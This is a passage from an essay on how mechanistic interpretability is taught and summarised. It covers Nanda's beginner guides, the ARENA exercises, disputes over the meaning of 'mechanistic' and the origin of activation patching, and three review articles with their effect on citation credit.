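His other guides set out what beginners should do and in what order. Nanda and Smith listed the essential skills because they thought people wildly overestimated what the work requires. In *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda set a test for each step. For general machine learning, the test was whether the reader could write and train a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. He kept this test easy so that people would move on to interpretability instead of first trying to master every branch of machine learning. He also published lists of open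 problems for readers who wanted a project.

The annotated reading lists address the kind of research debt that Olah and Carter called noise. For many papers, Nanda tells readers which parts to study closely and which to skip. In the 2024 version, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, he recommends the transformer circuits paper for the residual stream, the two parts of an attention head and the induction heads. He tells readers to skip its eigenvalues and tensor products, which he says have "the worst effort per unit insight". He also passes on a criticism that the paper overstates how completely anyone can understand even a tiny attention-only model.

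By September 2025, Nanda had turned the advice into a program with three stages. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025) allows at most a month for the basics. By then, a reader who started with some Python and introductory machine learning should be able to program a simple transformer and apply four techniques to a small model: activation patching, linear probes, sparse autoencoders, and a search for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly.

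1. Have a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run GPT-2 small on all of them and record the residual stream at a middle layer.
3. Subtract the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones, which gives a "happiness" vector.
4. Add this vector to the stream while the model writes, and have another model rate whether the text has become happier.

After the first month, Nanda suggests two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, then longer projects in sprints of one or two weeks. He warns readers not to spend months on papers before writing any code. This is good advice for people who want to start experimenting, but it leaves little time to learn what earlier researchers did.

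### The ARENA exercises

Many of the coding exercises that Nanda recommends come from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Callum McDougall created and runs it, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*. The exercise notebooks and solutions are free.

ARENA also runs as an intensive course. *ARENA 2.0* describes the second run, which lasted six weeks in May and June 2023. It covered neural networks, transformers and mechanistic interpretability, reinforcement learning and large-scale training, and ended with each student doing their own project. The seventh run took place in January and February 2026. In the *ARENA 7.0 call for applicants*, the organizers report that former students have become safety engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and that some have founded their own organizations.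 The list shows that the course can lead to a job, but not what share of students found one or how many of them would have done so anyway.

The exercises follow current research closely. *New ARENA material* announces eight further sets, several of which guide students through replicating a recent paper. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, one of the main writers explains that an interpretability topic should be an active area of research. Partly for this reason, the writer made no exercises on causal tracing, a version of activation patching, though they granted that its ideas had been influential. A short course has to omit some topics, and this rule favors current research over the work that led to it.

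### What the guides earned

When AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, interviewed Nanda in February 2023, he had left Anthropic and was working independently, partly on resources to help build the field. Nanda, whose highest degree is a bachelor's, then joined Google DeepMind as an individual researcher and took over its interpretability team a few months later, when its head stepped down. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, the host credited him with mentoring about 50 people, seven of whom had gone on to important work at leading AI companies.

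Olah and Carter complained in 2017 that distillers had no career path. Nanda's career looks like a counterexample, but nobody can tell how much of it he owes to the guides. He had also co-written the transformer circuits paper and reverse engineered a small network that learned modular addition. In the interview he attributes his success mostly to luck, entering a tiny field just before it grew, and enjoying supervision more than most researchers do. When he advises people who want to work at an AI company, he stresses research and engineering skill, and calls a paper "a portable credential" that counts wherever its author wrote it. He also says useful work on open-source software would make him more likely to answer a stranger's email.

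Scholars have cited the guides too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) list several pieces by Nanda among the field's most accessible introductions. They cite these pieces to explain why a proper review was needed, since the existing introductions were "scattered in a blog or list format". They recommend the guides to beginners but do not credit them with any idea.

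Nanda seems to see the work in a similar way. He and Stefan Heimersheim wrote a note on how to use activation patching and interpret the results. He recommends it in the 2024 reading list because it brings together ideas that were implicit in many papers and in researchers' heads. But he adds that it is not really a paper, because it contains no original research and only tries to reduce research debt. He uses Olah and Carter's term but keeps the division between explanation and research that they wanted to abolish.

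### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The most serious criticism of the history in these guides came from researchers who had studied language models for years but called their work something else. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability".

- In the narrow technical sense, it means finding the causal mechanisms inside a network that turn inputs into outputs, which requires experiments that change the network's internal values.
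- In the broad technical sense, it means any description of a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it means whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces.
- In the broad cultural sense, it means all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

The table applies them to four invented studies.

| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
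|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguists swap activations between two sentences to see what changes the answer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linguists train a probe to read grammar from activations | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Newcomers from an AI safety forum collect the texts that activate a neuron | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linguists compare a model's answers to many questions | No | No | No | Yes |

The third study is mechanistic under the community-based definition, and the first is not. Requiring causal evidence reverses this. Some researchers use an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads don't meet this definition because they explain only one step of the process, yet Nanda gives them as an example of an end-to-end circuit.

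Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to the term's history. Olah coined it for the Circuits thread in Distill, when machine learning mostly meant image classification. The dominant way to interpret an image model was saliency, which highlights the pixels that matter most to its output. Researchers were growing skeptical of this method, and Olah wanted a name that would distinguish the study of circuits, a new approach in computer vision, from saliency.

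Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had been analyzing what language models represent internally since at least 2016. They studied individual neurons, trained probes and examined attention patterns, and some checked their findings by intervening on the model. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the field's main conferences, which added a regular track for such work in 2020. When Olah's group moved from images to language in 2021, it entered a field that already had much the same goals and methods. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers did not engage with the researchers already there.

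The two groups also published in different places. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, and took up interpretability because they believed that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding it might help. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, internet forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers did not know the community existed, and the newcomers may have mistaken those researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

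Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers into the two communities by how the lead authors entered the field and whom they know. Some of the separation between the communities therefore follows from how they are defined, but the difference in where people published does not.

Saphra and Wiegreffe use Nanda's glossary as evidence that the term "mechanistic interpretability" had become cultural. In a passage on the wider field, Nanda writes that mechanistic interpretability "mostly feels distinct" in its culture, its taste in research and the evidence its members care about. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that he avoided a strict technical definition, which is a little unfair because his first entry defines the field as reverse engineering networks from their learned weights into algorithms that people can understand. He also warns readers that he is biased and knows much less about interpretability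 outside his own area. But his definition did not settle which work he counted as part of the field, as his entry on activation patching shows.

### Who invented activation patching

Activation patching is one of the two techniques Nanda recommends first to readers who feel overwhelmed. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activations. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one activation with the saved value from the first run. If this makes the model more likely to answer "Paris", that activation carries information about where the Eiffel Tower is. Both prompts are about the location of a famous building, so patching an activation that only marks this kind of prompt doesn't change the result. The researcher can repeat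 the test on other activations to narrow down which ones matter.

Activation patching is the interchange intervention of causal abstraction under another name. Nanda's glossary entry calls it "a technique introduced in the ROME paper". Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method for editing single facts in a language model, in 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe reply that two groups had already applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020, one led by Jesse Vig and the other by Atticus Geiger, who later led the work on causal abstraction. They also note that Nanda classifies activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, the method whose paper he credits with introducing it.

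Both 2020 papers changed a network's internal values to find out what those values cause, so they were mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. They came out the same year as the first article of the Circuits thread, and a year before Olah's group published on language models. A history based on methods would have included them. The glossary's version is closer to a history based on community, though the fit isn't perfect, because it includes ROME, which also came from outside the community.

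The different names make such a mistake easy to repeat. Vig called his approach causal mediation analysis, and Geiger's group uses the term interchange interventions. A student who learns the technique as "activation patching" and searches for that phrase is unlikely to find either paper, and so cites ROME, as the guide does. Reviewers who learned the technique the same way don't notice the error, and the next student finds it in a published paper, where it looks more reliable than in a glossary. Vig and Geiger lose citations, which count toward jobs and grants, and later researchers miss whatever the earlier groups had learned about using the method.

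The history of probes shows what that second loss can involve. As Saphra and Wiegreffe recount, NLP researchers found in 2018 and 2019 that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. The field responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders later ran into a similar problem with the nearly random autoencoders that Shi and colleagues describe. Anyone who knew about the earlier episode would have had a reason to try a random baseline early. The example only illustrates what forgetting can lead to, since some of the people who built sparse autoencoders may well have known about the problem with probes.

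### How much the guides explain

Saphra and Wiegreffe say that popular tutorials and guides often begin their account of research on language models in 2021 or 2022, which gives newcomers a narrow view of the past. Their footnote gives three examples. Nanda is an author of one and the guest in another, a podcast interview. Saphra and Wiegreffe did not count how many guides exist or how many start that late, but their claim fits Nanda's 2024 list, where the section on foundational work opens with the transformer circuits paper from 2021.

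Their evidence that people were rediscovering old results comes mainly from social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Both know the older literature well and are probably right about the precedents, but their posts do not show why the authors missed them.

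The timing also suggests that the guides did not start the problem. By Saphra and Wiegreffe's own account, the two communities were already separate in 2021, when Olah's group moved to language models. Nanda's glossary appeared the following year. Belinkov's complaint was about a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and Hendrycks, an established machine learning researcher, is unlikely to have learned the field from a beginner's glossary. ROME might also have received most of the credit for activation patching without the guides, since it was a popular paper that demonstrated the technique on a striking example.

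The texts therefore show that a widely read guide gave the wrong origin for a central technique and that researchers outside the community saw their work overlooked, but they don't show that the first caused the second. Comparing citations would be a stronger test. If the glossary made a difference, people who trained with it should cite ROME without Vig or Geiger in papers on activation patching more often than people who entered the field another way, and the gap should appear only after 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe did not attempt this test. They aimed to explain a confusing word, and the history they give is enough for that purpose.

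### In defense of the guides

Nanda's reading list is for people with little time who want to reach current research quickly, and he never presented it as a history. He tells readers that he deliberately ignores the academic norm of citing whoever was first, strongly favors recent work, and recommends a lot of his own. Calculus students likewise learn derivatives without reading Leibniz, and few people consider that unfair to him.

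The comparison with calculus is imperfect because Vig, unlike Leibniz, might need the citations. Calculus also has historians and standard textbooks that record who introduced what. Mechanistic interpretability had few such works in 2022, so a guide that its author hoped would become "a canonical source" also had to serve as the literature review. An author can reasonably leave a paper off a reading list to save readers time, but saying that a different paper introduced the technique is a factual error that half a sentence would correct.

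The older work was not easy for outsiders to find, either. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite an analysis of papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, in which papers citing the main computer vision conference outnumbered those citing any of the main NLP conferences by more than three to one. Machine learning researchers saw vision as the core of their subject and language as an application, and many people working on NLP interpretability had struggled to find an audience. Someone who came to the field through an AI safety forum was unlikely to come across their papers.

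Nanda did point to some of this work. The glossary has an entry on research into BERT, a Google language model that NLP researchers studied intensively, with a link to a survey. It also links to a literature review on probing. But these links are under headings for the broader field and for non-mechanistic techniques, where a hurried beginner has least reason to look. Nanda also sorted some work he had not read closely. When a reader of his first annotated list asked why he had filed a survey of methods for studying networks' internal structure under the rest of interpretability, he replied that this was a fair point and that he had "only vaguely skimmed" the survey.

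The guides also helped the field they described so incompletely. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic interpretability community with making interpretability newly popular, and say that nobody should take the resulting interest, energy and opportunities for granted. Charities have given millions of dollars in grants for this research, and many NLP researchers now call their own work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't single out the community's teaching material for credit, but a community that grew by attracting people from other fields needed some way to train them, and free guides and exercises were an obvious way to do it. Vig and Geiger may have lost citations to ROME but gained a much larger audience for their kind of research.

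### What later versions changed

Nanda's glossary still credits ROME with introducing activation patching and lists ROME among the techniques that are not mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe thank Nanda for discussion and feedback, so he probably knows of their objection. The error has most likely survived because he has moved on to other work and nobody is responsible for maintaining an old glossary.

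The newer guides are better, though they mostly leave out who came first. In the 2024 list, Nanda gives causal mediation analysis, interchange interventions, causal tracing and resample ablations as other names for activation patching. A reader who searches for the first two names will find the older literature. Nanda also recommends a later paper by Geiger and warns about how its method can mislead, but he does not say who used activation patching first.

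In the 2025 guide, he sends beginners to a review article by Javier Ferrando and colleagues for the core techniques, so his own summaries can cover less. He says researchers don't agree on how to define mechanistic interpretability, and he argues for a broad definition. When a reader asked whether "mechanistic" requires causal evidence, he answered that the word's meaning had drifted, and that he now asks separately whether a study uses a model's internals and whether it is rigorous. A 2026 survey goes further and starts the field's history earlier.

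The treatment of probes has changed the most. NLP researchers had used them since 2016, and the glossary lists them among the non-mechanistic techniques. In the 2025 guide, they are one of four techniques a beginner has to master in the first month, and ARENA now teaches them in its interpretability chapter. Students of mechanistic interpretability therefore learn one of the older field's main methods at the start, whether or not anyone tells them where it came from.

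## Review articles and the concepts they fix

Review articles are a partial exception to Olah and Carter's complaint that research communities don't reward distillation. A review organizes and assesses other people's work, and universities already count it as a publication. A review in a journal also carries more authority than a reading list, so researchers are more likely to copy its definitions and its account of the field's history.

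Three large reviews of mechanistic interpretability appeared between 2024 and 2026. Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves of the University of Amsterdam published *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* in the refereed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They present the review as a way to address research debt, and cite Olah and Carter.

In September 2025, the same journal published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review that sets out what the field should work on next. Its 29 authors include Nanda, Geiger, and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the January 2025 preprint, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, combined the authors' views on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. Individual authors do not necessarily agree with everything in the review.

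The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors. Fazl Barez and Tung-Yu Wu were the core contributors, and the five senior advisors include Yoshua Bengio. Naomi Saphra, who in 2024 criticized the field's account of its own history, is also an author.

### Where each review draws the boundaries

Bereska and Gavves divide interpretability into four approaches. Behavioral methods compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Attributional methods trace an output back to parts of the input, and concept-based methods look for high-level ideas in a model's activations. Mechanistic methods start from the model's smallest parts and work up to the algorithm those parts carry out.

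Sharkey and colleagues instead organize the field by what remains to be done, grouped into methods, applications and social problems. They describe two main kinds of method. Some researchers reverse engineer a network by breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Others start with a concept and search for the parts that represent it.

Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims by changing those internals. This is close to what Saphra and Wiegreffe called the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic".

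Reviews disagree about whether a probe trained to read a word's part of speech from a model's activations counts as mechanistic interpretability. Bereska and Gavves class such probes as concept-based, which would put them outside mechanistic interpretability, although their table of mechanistic methods includes probing. Sharkey and colleagues treat the search for chosen concepts as part of mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues consider the probe mechanistic only if someone uses its results to intervene on the model.

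Reviews also differ in how they classify causal abstraction. Bereska and Gavves include it among the mechanistic methods. Barez and colleagues call it "arguably mechanistic" but cover it only briefly, because it needs a separate theoretical framework. A student who relied on their survey would learn how to carry out interchange interventions but little of the theory that connects them to other methods.

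### Features and circuits

| Review | Feature | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | A unit that "cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors"; alternatively, what a network "would ideally assign to individual neurons" if it had enough of them | "Sub-graphs of the network, consisting of features and the weights connecting them" |
| Sharkey and colleagues | No settled definition: "Satisfying formal definitions are elusive" | The introduction refers to circuits "of components" |
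| Barez and colleagues | "A geometric structure in the model's activation space" that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression | "A subgraph of the model's computational graph", made of components or features |

Researchers use "feature" for several different things, so Sharkey and colleagues avoid some of the confusion by calling the units that a sparse autoencoder learns "latents". The other definitions lead to different answers in particular cases. The first row below is a published finding, and the other rows are simplified examples.

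| Candidate | Bereska and Gavves, first definition | Bereska and Gavves, alternative | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A circle representing the days of the week, which a model uses for calendar arithmetic | Yes | No, since one neuron cannot hold a circle | Yes |
| A "dog" direction that is only a mixture of directions for separate breeds | No | Depends on the size of the imagined network | Yes, if it affects the output |
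| Information that a probe can read but nobody has changed | Only if it is irreducible | Perhaps | Not yet |
| A pattern that matters to the model but that no person can name | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because Barez and colleagues first say that features correspond to "human-interpretable" concepts, but their formal definition includes concepts that people cannot describe.

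Each definition also requires different evidence. To satisfy Bereska and Gavves's first definition, a researcher has to show that nothing simpler underlies a feature, which no finite set of experiments can fully establish. Barez and colleagues ask for an intervention, which researchers can perform, but their definition is so permissive that features become hard to count. They warn, for instance, that a direction which controls whether a model refuses requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusal. This matters for the superposition hypothesis, which depends on comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions. If any structure with a causal effect counts as a feature, overlapping candidates could make features outnumber dimensions in almost any network.

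The definitions of a circuit differ less, but they also affect which research qualifies. A 2023 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues found the attention heads that GPT-2 uses to identify who receives an object in a sentence. Bereska and Gavves cite this as circuit analysis, but their own definition excludes it because attention heads are not features. Barez and colleagues accept both heads and features. They also distinguish two research programs that use the word "circuit". In one, researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability across many inputs, and in the other, they trace how features lead to the model's decision on a single input.

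### From hypothesis to definition

Bereska and Gavves label six claims as hypotheses. The first two are superposition and the claim that features are directions. The next two are weak universality, the claim that different networks reach similar solutions, and strong universality, the claim that they develop the same features and circuits. The last two, from a writer who uses the name janus, are that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the processes that produced it, and that such a model can simulate agents with any goals.

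Bereska and Gavves label the claim that features are directions a hypothesis, and they describe the circle of weekdays as a convincing counterexample to its strict form. Yet they begin the next part of the review with "Having defined features as directions in activation space", although they had defined features without mentioning directions. A reader who starts there would take the conjecture as part of the meaning of "feature".

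They also word their statement of superposition differently from the others. They write that networks represent more features than they have neurons, while the two later reviews compare features with dimensions. Like Elhage and colleagues, they reserve the word "neuron" for spaces whose axes have a special role, which excludes the residual stream. Read literally, their hypothesis therefore covers the MLP neurons, where Linsefors doubts that superposition occurs, but not the residual stream, where Linsefors expects it.

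Sharkey and colleagues are more careful about both claims. They distinguish a weak linear hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts as directions, from a strong one, that networks represent all concepts this way, and report that the strong version is false for some models. They also leave open whether superposition is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful". But they state flatly in a heading that networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components, among which they include neurons. Cammarata and the researchers at Anthropic challenged that view a year later.

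Barez and colleagues discuss four hypotheses and say that none has a rigorous proof. They keep superposition, linear representation and universality, but replace the claims about simulation with one about introspection. This "privileged access" hypothesis is that a language model can report things about its own computation that outsiders could not reliably infer from its behavior. They find the evidence mixed. Some models can detect when researchers insert a concept into their activations, but in another study models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) than at predicting other models'.

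### The 2026 evaluation framework

Barez and colleagues also propose a common framework for judging interpretability results, with five dimensions and three measures for each. They complain that researchers often test methods on favorable examples, leave out simple baselines, and prefer explanations that people find persuasive to ones that are faithful to the model.

| Dimension | What it tests | Example of a measure |
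|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions | Correlation between the scores and the effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behavior the identified parts explain | Share of performance that remains when a reconstruction replaces the real activations |
| Stability | Whether a finding survives changes that should not matter | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
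| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Share of performance lost when researchers disable the parts |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | Improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

In an invented example, a model scores 0.8 on a task and a researcher proposes a circuit for it. Disabling the circuit lowers the score by 0.6, to 0.2, so the circuit's necessity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Disabling the rest of the model instead lowers the score to 0.6, so the circuit's sufficiency is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If disabling the circuit also lowers the scores on two unrelated tasks by 0.1 and 0.5, its specificity is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.5.

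Suppose a model has a backup that takes over completely when a circuit fails. The circuit's necessity is then 0, but its sufficiency is unchanged because it still works as well on its own. A paper that reported only one of these numbers would be misleading, which is a good reason to ask for both.

The framework leaves some important choices open. To measure completeness, a researcher can compare a reconstruction with an ablated model, one in which something uninformative replaces the activations. Barez and colleagues allow this to be zeros, averages or random noise. The score is

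(reconstructed loss − ablated loss) / (original loss − ablated loss)

where loss measures the model's prediction error. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.4. If setting the activations to zero gives a loss of 7.0, the score is 3.6/4.0 = 90 percent. If replacing them with averages gives 4.0, the same reconstruction scores 0.6/1.0 = 60 percent. Two groups could follow the framework correctly and still publish numbers that nobody can compare.

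Even with the higher score, the loss could be as serious as the ones Bushnaq estimated. Sharkey and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-4, where inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents reduced performance to that of a model trained with 10 percent of the compute.

### Orientations, notebooks and an older history

Barez and colleagues describe six orientations in current research:

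- Pragmatic researchers want useful safety tools, such as steering and monitoring, even without a full explanation of the model.
- Ambitious researchers want that full explanation.
- Developmental researchers study how a model's abilities form during training, partly to anticipate new ones.
- Interpretability across time looks for the causes of a model's behavior in its history.
- Introspective researchers test whether models can explain themselves.
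- Automated interpretability hands parts of the research to software.

A researcher can hold more than one of these six orientations, because the first two differ in their goals, the next two in what they study, and the last two in how they work. For example, someone could use automated tools to study training for a practical safety purpose. Barez and colleagues don't recommend one orientation over the others.

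They also released notebooks with code that readers can run to reproduce the main findings. Few of Distill's readers had opened its notebooks, but working code saves readers who want to use a method much of the interpretive labor that a prose summary leaves them.

The survey's map of the field uses orange for formally published citations and green for those that have not been through peer review. By that rule, the transformer circuits framework and "Toy Models of Superposition" would be green, since Anthropic published both itself, while the main paper on causal abstraction would be orange. The colors help newcomers who can't tell a company's web page from a journal article, but they are a poor guide to quality. Outside groups replicated much of the toy models paper before it appeared, which is a stronger check than many refereed papers get.

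The survey's history goes back to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 analysis of what simple networks can and cannot represent, and to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on neurons that encoded interpretable properties. Barez and colleagues compare today's search for circuits with 1990s work that extracted small rule-based machines from recurrent networks. They also trace sparse autoencoders to earlier research on sparse coding. The history is meant to help readers tell new methods from old ideas in new settings, and recognize debates the field has had before.

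The survey partly answers Saphra and Wiegreffe's criticism of guides that begin in 2021 or 2022, because it includes the language researchers who popularized probes and describes 2016 to 2019 as a productive period for that work. By contrast, Bereska and Gavves's table of methods lists the ROME paper and one from 2023 as key examples of activation patching, but omits the 2020 papers by Vig's and Geiger's groups. A student who used the table to find a citation would end up with the same paper as a reader of Nanda's glossary.

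### Whether a very long survey reduces research debt

The main text of the 2026 survey runs to about 120 pages, plus nearly 50 pages of references. At 15 minutes a page, the main text would take 30 hours to read. If an ordinary paper takes three hours, as in the invented example in the first section, the survey saves time for anyone who would otherwise need more than ten papers to learn the same things, which includes most newcomers to the whole field. An experienced researcher who needs one method can read a single chapter, and the common notation makes that easier.

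A survey deals mainly with the form of research debt that Olah and Carter called noise. It is less effective against poor exposition, because it has room for only a page or two on an idea that needs a long explanation. Readers who want to use the idea still have to read the original paper.

Surveys can also add to the noise. Sharkey and colleagues list nine recent reviews of the field and related topics, and Barez and colleagues name eight that they build on, with some overlap. Each new survey tends to introduce its own categories. The 2026 survey adds five evaluation dimensions, fifteen measures and six orientations, which readers must learn on top of the vocabulary they already need.

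The survey also covers work only up to about the middle of 2026. Goodfire published its case for neurons that October, a month before the survey came out, but the survey still uses polysemantic neurons as a reason to look for other units. A review of a fast-moving field needs regular revision, but authors have little reason to correct an old explainer, as Nanda's glossary showed.

On balance, the survey probably reduces research debt for people who use it as a reference. Its clearest contributions are the history, the notebooks and the explicit standards of evidence. Its definitions will help less if the next large review replaces them.

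### What happens to papers after a review cites them

Even a good review may reduce the credit that goes to the researchers whose work it summarizes. McMahan and McFarland (2021) studied this in *Creative Destruction*, a sociology paper, using about 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. They counted as reviews only articles in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to summarize a field. These reviews cited about 509,000 of the 5.9 million articles at least once.

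Interest in most papers rises for a few years and then fades, so simply comparing citation counts before and after a review would be misleading. McMahan and McFarland therefore estimated a separate citation curve for each article and looked for a change after a review cited it. They excluded citations from the reviews themselves and controlled for how often an article appeared alongside reviewed work without being reviewed, because reviewers may choose papers that were already on a different citation path. Fitting so many curves takes a lot of computing, so they used a sample of 144,097 articles and repeated the analysis on other samples.

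For an average article, their model multiplies expected yearly citations after r reviews by

e^(−0.119 × log₂(1 + r))

This formula gives 11 percent fewer citations in every later year after one review, and 21 percent fewer after a third. McMahan and McFarland, however, put the loss after a third review at about 30 percent.

The loss is larger for the kinds of articles that reviews cite. Among these, the median multiplier for a first review was 0.617, so a paper on course for 20 citations a year would get about 12. The expected number of citations rose for around 30 percent of reviewed articles. It more than doubled for about 12 percent of those, or less than 4 percent of all reviewed articles.

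McMahan and McFarland then examined which papers authors cite together, comparing the seven years before a review with the seven years after. They matched about 6,500 reviews with similar articles published elsewhere, many of them also reviews. After an Annual Review, the literature became more centralized. Tight groups of papers loosened, and more of the connections ran through a few works that had linked those groups. The effects were small, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation or less.

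Their explanation is that later authors often cite the review in place of the papers it discusses, while a few exemplary papers come to represent the whole field. The reviewer partly determines which papers those are. McMahan (2021), in *Does Research Being in a Review Article Cannibalize Your Citations*, calls this selection "opinionated" and warns that it may reinforce existing barriers, such as those based on gender or race.

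Olah and Carter wanted people who explain research to get credit as researchers do, and people who write prestigious reviews already seem to get it. But if a reader cites the review instead of the experiment, the review's writer gets some of the credit that would have gone to the person who did the experiment. This does the most harm to researchers who still need citations to get a job or a grant, which complicates the case for rewarding distillation more.

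### Why interpretability may be different

The study is observational, so it can't completely rule out that reviewers tend to choose papers that were about to become less popular anyway. There are also reasons to doubt that its numbers apply to interpretability.

The Annual Reviews have an unusual status, and nobody commissioned the three interpretability reviews as official accounts of the field. Reviews like these would mostly belong to the comparison group in the matched comparison. The finding that an Annual Review reshapes a field more than other reviews do is therefore no evidence that these three have reshaped interpretability.

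McMahan and McFarland also studied journal articles and did not include conference proceedings, while much interpretability work appears at conferences, on company websites and on forums. They suggest that authors cite reviews because the number of references they can include is limited, but a survey with nearly 50 pages of references had no such limit. With so many reviews available, later authors may also not all cite the same one.

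Finally, the citation analysis used only articles with at least ten years of records. "Toy Models of Superposition" was four years old in 2026, and the oldest of the three reviews was two. A proper test would compare papers that Bereska and Gavves cited with similar papers they left out, once enough years have passed.

One small example fits the pattern. Bereska and Gavves credit a 2023 study by Chughtai and colleagues with finding evidence for weak but not strong universality. When Barez and colleagues discuss weak and strong universality, they cite Bereska and Gavves but not that study. For the weak version of the linear hypothesis, however, Barez and colleagues cite both Sharkey and colleagues' review and the earlier text by Smith that the review relied on, so Smith kept the credit.

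### Signs that a review sets the agenda

Most citations to a review show only that a later author knew of it. Sharkey and colleagues list Bereska and Gavves's 2024 review among recent ones and mention its division of the field into four approaches, but they divide the field differently. Barez and colleagues also depart from the four approaches, though they keep some of the labels.

Adoption is easier to trace. The distinction between weak and strong universality appears in the 2024 and 2026 reviews with nearly the same meaning. It affects what counts as evidence, because a complete explanation of one model may not transfer to another if only weak universality holds. The 2026 review similarly adopted the distinction between weak and strong linear representation from the 2025 review. Others had drawn both distinctions before the reviewers spread them.

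Saphra and Wiegreffe's much shorter paper, which describes the competing meanings of "mechanistic", may have had more influence on how the reviews define their subject. Sharkey and colleagues cited it and specified that they were using the word in a technical sense. Barez and colleagues cited it to explain why the field needs more precise terms, and then set out their two tests.

There is weaker evidence that researchers have adopted the 2025 list of open problems. Sharkey and colleagues list eight weaknesses of sparse autoencoders and related methods, including their cost, their reconstruction errors and their dependence on the training data. They urge researchers to try very different approaches, such as decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations. The 2026 survey organizes its chapter on open problems differently. Both reviews recommend better benchmarks and work on a wider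 range of models, but researchers could have reached those conclusions from their own experience.

Later work on these problems would also be hard to credit to the review, because many of its authors were already researching them. For example, when Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field neglects weights, they cite a text by Chughtai and Bushnaq, two of the review's 29 authors.

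## What publication venues accept: rules from 2024 to 2026

When Distill closed in 2021, its editors no longer believed that having their own journal would earn explainers academic credit. Other venues have since written rules that cover explanatory work, and several no longer require a new result. But most of these venues reserve their higher honors for new research.

### The mechanistic interpretability workshops

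The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) was a small event attached to a leading conference. Its seven organizers, who included Nanda, Geiger and Barez, asked mainly for papers "outlining new research". They also welcomed work that helps the field in "less standard ways", such as negative results, software, coding tutorials like ARENA's, and "distillations of key and poorly explained concepts". The request for distillations repeats Olah and Carter's proposal almost in their own words.

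The organizers gave the transformer circuits framework as their example of a distillation, but it reported induction heads as well as restating known mathematics. A paper that only explained another group's method would contribute less. The organizers also planned to judge all submissions, including distillations, on "originality and novelty", technical strength and relevance. A generous reviewer could treat a new explanation as original, but Beame's experience of conference committees in 2008 suggests that many would not.

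The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted 93 papers, but its organizers do not say how many were distillations. The prizes of $1,000, $500 and $250 went to papers on the geometry of concepts in language models, a method for reading information from activations, and tests of the circuit hypothesis. The two honorable mentions were on problems with counterfactual explanations and ways to measure progress in dictionary learning. Judging by their titles, none of the five was a distillation. In the call, however, the organizers named introductory materials and beginner-friendly tutorials as a significant reason for the field's rapid growth.

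The announcements for later workshops were vaguer. In July 2025, Nanda wrote on behalf of the organizers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS that they wanted "new research" and would welcome any submission that argued convincingly for how it furthers the field. A month later, the organizers added that they took "an expansive view" of what this could mean. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited work on "all aspects" of the subject and gave methods, tools, applications, evaluations and theory as examples. None of the three announcements mentioned distillations. An author can still argue that an explainer furthers the field, which the organizers had already accepted in 2024.

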